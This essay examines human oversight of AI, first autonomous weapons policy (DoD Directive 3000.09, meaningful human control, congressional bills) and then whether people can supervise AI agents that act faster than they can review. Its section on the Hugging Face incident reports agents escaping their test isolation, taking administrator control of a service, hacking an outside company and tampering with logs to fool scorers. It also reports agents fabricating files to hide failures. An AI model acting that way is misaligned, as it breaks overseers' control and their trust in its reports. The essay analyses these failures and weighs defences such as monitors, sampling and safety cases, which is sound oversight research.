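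Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but not to control it manually. Once deployed, the weapon can operate by itself. This supports Horowitz's point that US policy doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack.

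In a hypothetical case, a commander checks that a valley has no civilians in it, then sends a drone to search it for two hours and destroy any tanks it finds. The drone chooses its targets alone. This could satisfy the directive. But if families fleeing on tractors enter the valley after 90 minutes, the commander's judgement is out of date, and the families' safety depends on whether the drone can tell a tractor from a tank. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to decide whether two hours is too long. As Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes, the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

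The directive's review process is more definite. Basumallik and colleagues explain that senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development begins and before its use in operations. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Some systems are exempt, including certain human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden attack.

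The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to report again if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

The directive may change. On 5 June, in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days, with yearly reviews after that. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, the memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. In July, Just Security published a call to update the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

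### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out the best-known theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that control does not depend on someone pressing a button at the right moment, and set two conditions for it.

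The first is tracking, which requires the system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Patriot's designers and crew wanted to shoot down enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft. In the Tornado's case, the system responded to a flight path that an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft could share, so it failed to track their reason to spare the aircraft.

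The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An organisation cannot meet this condition by putting an untrained operator at the controls. If the Patriot crew didn't know how broad the software's criteria were, and the engineers who did know had not foreseen these airspace conditions, it is hard to find anyone who had the necessary understanding.

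This theory gives more weight to development than most accounts of oversight do. A designer who understands a weapon, sets its limits and accepts responsibility for them could satisfy the tracing condition even if no one approves each shot, but a data worker who labelled pictures of vehicles without knowing their purpose could not. Tracking also has to hold wherever the weapon is used, so designers cannot establish it before release for places they know nothing about. The theory does not specify how reliable tracking has to be, so engineers would still have to set an acceptable failure rate.

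### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed who should set the limits on military AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies should set the limits, and it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

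Each side had a reasonable argument. A developer knows more than a general about how its model fails, but voters did not choose the developer to decide how the country fights. In safety engineering terms, a supplier's restriction is an additional safeguard, and it is fairly independent because the Pentagon cannot waive it. But it is hard to enforce, since a supplier may see little of a classified operation. Without it, an autonomous weapon would still be subject to the law of armed conflict and to a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. The General Services Administration's draft "no refusals" requirement raised the same conflict in civilian contracts.

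O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that US forces used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January and on the first day of the war with Iran. Some people speculated that Claude played a part in a missile strike on an Iranian school, which killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker placed more of the responsibility on Maven, a system that analyses intelligence to find targets, and on the officials behind it. He argued that Maven had relied on old information about the building, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If he is right, a requirement for human approval would not have saved the school unless the person approving the strike had newer information.

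### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress usually legislates on the military through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with detailed rules on autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the rules to the dispute with Anthropic. The rules would prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons, from tracking or profiling people in the United States, and from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The lethal force rule repeats the directive's wording, so it would not ban every weapon that selects its own targets.

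The committee added specific requirements to the wording. According to Arms Control Today, systems would have to allow supervision, give operators adequate data, include ways to intervene and restore manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The text would also write the directive's review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. In the same text, the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

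According to Arms Control Today, most of the committee's text comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot. Kelly contributed the requirement that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The Coons–Reed bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the Pentagon to classify each system by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to life, and operators to keep a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

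O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. His original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), is less strict. It defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. But it requires design features for this only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision and intervention only "when appropriate given system design". It also sets out how the Pentagon could certify a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision.

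The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues say it would give the department a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft failed to strengthen requirements for human control. The House version does go further in one respect. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it includes a provision on guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, which would cover a system like Maven.

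None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill in July, but the committee's version stalled in the Senate because Democrats objected to the level of spending and the conflict with Iran (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Staff began reconciling the two versions in September. In mid-November, Legal 500 still considered enactment likely but expected no floor vote before December. Negotiations were continuing on 28 November (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026), and the final text on human control could differ from both versions.

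### The case for speed and the case for binding limits

The military case for speed is strongest in missile defence. Suppose six missiles approach at one kilometre a second and a ship's radar detects them 40 kilometres away. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the last approval comes 20 seconds after the missiles arrive. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio link, which makes the drone useless if it must wait for approval. For both reasons, a country that requires human approval could lose to one that does not.

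In a January memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Announcing a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same report says drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

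Supporters of binding limits do not trust a policy that the department can revise or waive on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked Congress to ensure that members of the armed forces hold "final decision-making authority" over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for safeguards in the same bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites its own poll, in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. The poll offered leaving decisions "entirely to AI systems" as the alternative, so the result is weak evidence of which kind of control people want.

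A law can also become outdated or prove too rigid. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules, it could set them to expire after a year or two, so that lawmakers have to revisit them.

The argument from speed applies to some weapons more than others. An officer facing six missiles has seconds, but planners who choose a building from a database could often take an hour to check whether it is now a school. Requiring approval for every shot would make some defences useless, but requiring a fresh check of every fixed target would be much less of a burden. Kelly's bill makes a similar distinction by stating that it does not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats, if human supervision remains part of their design. But Patriot is a weapon of that type, and supervision did not prevent it from shooting down the Tornado. When people have little time to decide,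 safety depends more on what engineers did beforehand, including how narrowly they defined a threat and whether they tested the system among friendly aircraft.

### What a claim about development leaves open

The supplier of a system that finds targets for drones might state that the system was "developed with a human in the loop". Thorough work before release could establish a good deal about the system, but the statement alone does not show that anyone did this work.

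| What these settings require | What human work before release can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A known failure rate for the person | How often trained operators caught planted errors in a trial | How often tired crews catch them in service |
| A warning of trouble | That a warning appears for the failures tested | Whether one appears for a failure nobody thought of |
| Enough time to act | How many seconds the design gives an operator | Whether the operator is also watching five other drones |
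| A working control | That testers could stop the system | Whether the control works when an enemy jams the link |
| Independent safeguards | Which safeguards the supplier built in | Whether the user has switched one off, as Uber did |
| Judgement over the use of force | That officials reviewed the design and its limits | Whether a commander knows who is in the valley today |
| A responsible person who understands the system | Who set the criteria for a target, and why | Whether the commander understands those criteria |

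Labelling helps make the system accurate but does not by itself meet any of these requirements. A supplier that can show only that people labelled its images has given a commander no estimate of how often an operator would catch a mistake.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. An auditor could check compliance with these rules, but the rules do not give an operator time or information once a weapon is in use.

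The bill that Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate would connect the two stages. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon able to select and attack targets without supervision, its testing director, who does not work for the supplier, would have to certify that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility. Independent testers would first try to jam and deceive the weapon, and the Pentagon would have to retest it after any significant software update. Published test standards would cover how well people and machines perform together. Operators would take regular tests on identifying targets without the system, and could report a poor display or an unreliable weapon without fear of reprisal.

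## Whether people can oversee AI agents that act faster than they can review

Lack of time left the Patriot crew dependent on their display, and it also becomes a problem in offices when AI agents take over the work. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its fraud system with an agent that reads claims, looks up records, writes to claimants and suspends payments. If this hypothetical agent proposes 200 actions an hour and a person needs one minute to check each, an hour of its work takes 200 minutes to check. The agency then needs more than three reviewers working without pause, or five if each can concentrate for 45 minutes in the hour.

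An agency with one reviewer, who can check 60 of the agent's 200 actions an hour, has three bad options. It can make the agent wait for approval, which slows it to 60 actions an hour. It can let the agent go ahead, so 140 actions an hour take effect unchecked and an eight-hour day leaves nearly 19 hours of reading. Or it can have the reviewer approve all 200 actions, which puts a human approval on record for each one but allows only 18 seconds for a review that takes a minute.

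### Approval fatigue and the limits of a log

The third option leads to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which an agent repeatedly asks its user for permission and the user stops paying close attention to the requests. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is usually also trying to get a job done with the agent, and must do so while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and trying to foresee its possible consequences.

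Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful plan if its steps look harmless one at a time. Suppose a manager tells the agency's agent to reduce the number of open appeals. The agent lists the appeals that lack a document, writes to each claimant asking for it within seven days, and closes the appeals of those who don't reply. But the post office has already returned letters sent to 60 of these claimants, and the agent read that in a different file on Monday. The reviewer who approves a closure the following week sees only that the claimant didn't reply within seven days.

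The General Services Administration's rule on recording intermediate steps would help an investigator reconstruct this later, but a reviewer would have to connect entries made days apart. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents' records as dense, long and spread across components that can change or disappear. They add that agents sometimes conceal failures, for instance by fabricating a file. One of their remedies is batch review, in which a person examines a whole logical unit of work once the agent finishes it. A reviewer who saw every step of one appeal together, including the returned letter, would have a much better chance of stopping it.

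### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues also argue, more pessimistically, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes judgement, alertness and knowledge of the work, which people maintain through practice. They get less practice as the agent takes over more of the work. The failures that remain are rare and unusual, so people need the most skill to handle them after their skills have declined. This extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents.

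This position paper reports no new experiment. It relies on studies of other kinds of automation, research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, and users' accounts of boredom. In one study it cites, experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. This is good evidence that overseers take shortcuts, but it doesn't establish that they became worse at catching errors over time, which the claim about degradation requires.

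Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions while the person tries to follow a plan in progress, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because reading them takes the same attention that people are already short of. Both arguments are reasonable, but finding out how far people can adapt requires long-term measurement, which hardly anyone has done.

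Mitchell and colleagues propose mostly organisational remedies for lost skill. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs. An employer could also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, a sign that attention may be slipping. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to rate employees.

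*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, published in October 2026, is a rare study of oversight as a regular job. It followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course in Germany, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, ran two workshops and collected four questionnaires.

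The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and called it "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore". They also didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. One tutor noticed treating the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. In the ninth week, the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback and added features to the screen. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more interesting, and a page for sharing examples gave them a sense of community. The tutors were still unsure of their impact, and the researchers conclude that a better screen can't fix this if overseers never see what their interventions achieve.

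Eight tutors on one course can't represent overseers in general, and the study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Still, these tutors became bored reviewing a minimum of five conversations a week, a tiny fraction of what the agency's reviewer faces in an hour. The agency should also consider that a reviewer who uses the filter to pick interesting cases may leave a dull but harmful pattern unread.

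### What happened to code review at one company

The best measurements of review capacity come from software, where programmers submit each proposed change as a "pull request" that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

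The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

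Reviewers did at least as much work as before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. By a rough calculation, the number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented in writing on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

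This caused no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The data cannot show whether much of the lost human review had been adding little or whether the damage takes longer than a few months to appear. The company was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

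The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Contributors classed as "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents at once, had a review rate below 30%, but their rate had been only about 50% before agents came into use. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also analysed open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

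### What people knew during the Hugging Face incident

In code review, a person at least has a regular opportunity to object. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so they had turned off safeguards that the company's public products use. The agents were working in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet.

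The agents did not need approval for each action. They were supervised by the staff who set up the test and by responders who reacted to alerts from a security monitoring tool. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had concentrated it on internal coding work instead of research tests like this one. In the terms used earlier, people were on the loop, and they had several chances to intervene.

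| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and added restrictions, and testing resumed on 7 July |
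| 11–13 July | Nothing yet about the break-in at Hugging Face, which was under way | – |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Staff stopped the active tests and began containment |
| 23–29 July | Further copies of the model family were still available | Staff shut down the family's workloads, stopped training the main model and found one last version |

Staff stopped the tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and the agents had downloaded private code, and stopping the tests could not undo the download. Stopping the model everywhere took longer because staff had to find every place it was running. OpenAI says it is now building tools to halt tests quickly by type of agent or task.

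Speed was only part of the problem, because people had more than three weeks to act between the June alert and the shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. The responders in June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of its existence or importance in early July. An agency could fail in the same way if a caseworker noticed that an agent was closing appeals improperly but the manager who could suspend it was never told.

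Outside researchers examined the agents more closely than they examined OpenAI's staff. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the unsanctioned channel, and that some tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring system would accept their cheating. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 7 to 13 July, although Redwood Research's version of the report gives a start date of 26 June. Both periods end before the shutdown, so the account of how staff responded relies largely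 on OpenAI's own statements.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors see. It also says that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated scorers and showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. The agents wrote openly about their deception in their reasoning. The evidence existed in this case, but nobody was reading it in time. In other cases, such as the appeals example, a log may not reveal a harmful plan.

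### Ways to use limited attention

If people can't review every action, the agency could require approval only for those it cannot reverse. If six of the agent's 200 hourly actions suspend a payment, one reviewer can spend five minutes on each and have half the hour free. Mitchell and colleagues support this kind of gate because it saves attention for decisions that need human judgement. It fails if someone misclassifies an action. A letter with a seven-day deadline looks harmless, and a suspended payment is technically reversible, but a claimant may lose a home in the meantime. The gate also has to be part of the payment software, outside the agent's control, so that the agent can't bypass it.

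Limits set in advance avoid the problem of speed because software can enforce them on every action. The agency might bar the agent from closing appeals or from suspending more than 20 payments a day. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and telecommunications. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's ability to contain and oversee it, because too much authority creates danger and too little creates needless delay. Limits work only if people think of the harm beforehand and enforce the limit properly. OpenAI's agents, for example, got past a limit the company had set on internet access.

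Sampling means that people check a random share of actions afterwards. If they check a share s, recognise a wrong action with probability d, and the agent makes the same mistake k times, the chance that they catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ.

Checking a 5% sample takes the agency's reviewer only ten minutes an hour. If reviewers notice 80% of the mistakes in the cases they check (d = 80%), they have a 4% chance of catching a mistake that happens once and an 87% chance of catching one that happens 50 times. Sampling therefore suits common errors whose harm the agency can repair, but it will probably miss a disastrous error that happens only once. Reviewers can improve their chances by sampling more heavily where trouble is likely. In OpenAI's test, the tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agency could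 similarly look first at cases where its agent has been stuck for a long time.

Automated monitors read everything and alert a person when something looks wrong. After the incident, OpenAI ran the review system from its coding product on records of the agents' behaviour. It found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is the best argument for monitors, but the result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, which by then knew what to look for.

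Monitors can also bring approval fatigue back. Suppose the agency's agent takes 4,800 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 48 false alarms a day and one true alarm roughly every two days. A person who has dismissed 100 false alarms may well dismiss the true one. Filtering the alerts automatically, as Anthropic does, reduces the load, but people will rarely see the alerts the filter wrongly discards unless they also review a sample of the discarded ones.

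Staff also need a rule for what to do after an alert. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying conduct, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Teams are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. In June, responders confirmed that the activity was real and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they should have paused it if the alert had counted as serious.

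A developer could also have to present a safety case before training or testing continues. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not cause unacceptable harm in stated conditions. Bosch and colleagues trace safety cases to fields like aviation and industrial control. People can take days to read one, so the agent's speed no longer matters. In July, OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. It had closed the routes they used, but a safety case should also have explained why the agents behaved that way and why they would not look for another route. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had increased during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had sometimes rewarded these attempts.

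The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the argument and wants to continue. METR therefore wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Even a good outside review will miss failures nobody has thought of, and it delays useful work.

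### Tasks that nobody can supervise

A stricter view is that an organisation should not give an agent a task that nobody can adequately supervise. Mitchell and colleagues do not propose a general rule, but complain that people rarely ask whether effective oversight of a given system is possible. Supporters of the stricter view can argue that every arrangement above assumes it is. If the agency can't say how often its reviewers would catch a wrongful closure, it has no basis for letting the agent close appeals.

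The main objection is that refusing to delegate also harms people. Claimants wait longer when people do all the work, and people also make mistakes. Some tasks, such as intercepting a missile, may be impossible at human speed. These are good reasons against a blanket ban, but they don't justify handing over a whole job when part of it would do. A consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues that a customer's wish for one-button autonomy would have to be broken into 250 separately testable parts. The agency could likewise let the agent find missing documents and draft letters, while a caseworker decides whether to close each appeal. The stricter view seems right for an action that could make someone lose their home and that no other safeguard covers.

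### What a contractor could still claim

These arrangements support different claims about human involvement. Baum and Laux's test distinguishes the arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What happens if every supervisor goes home | What the contractor could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for irreversible actions | Those actions wait and all others continue | A human is in the loop for the actions on this list |
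| Limits set in advance | The agent continues within its limits | People set the limits, and are on the loop if they can inspect results and revise them |
| Sampling | The agent continues and repeated errors go unnoticed | People are on the loop and check a stated share of actions afterwards |
| Automated monitors | Alerts go unanswered, and the agent continues unless the monitor can stop it | An automated system watches the agent, and people on the loop respond to its alerts |
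| Safety argument | The next stage of training does not begin | A human is in the loop for the decision to continue development |
| No delegation | The task waits | A person performs this task |

A contractor that says only "our agent has a human in the loop" could be describing the first row, the fifth or the last. It could also be describing a reviewer who approves 200 actions an hour, since each action waits for a click. A buyer can detect this by asking for two more numbers, how many actions the agent proposes in an hour and how many minutes a person needs to check one, and comparing them with the number of reviewers on duty.
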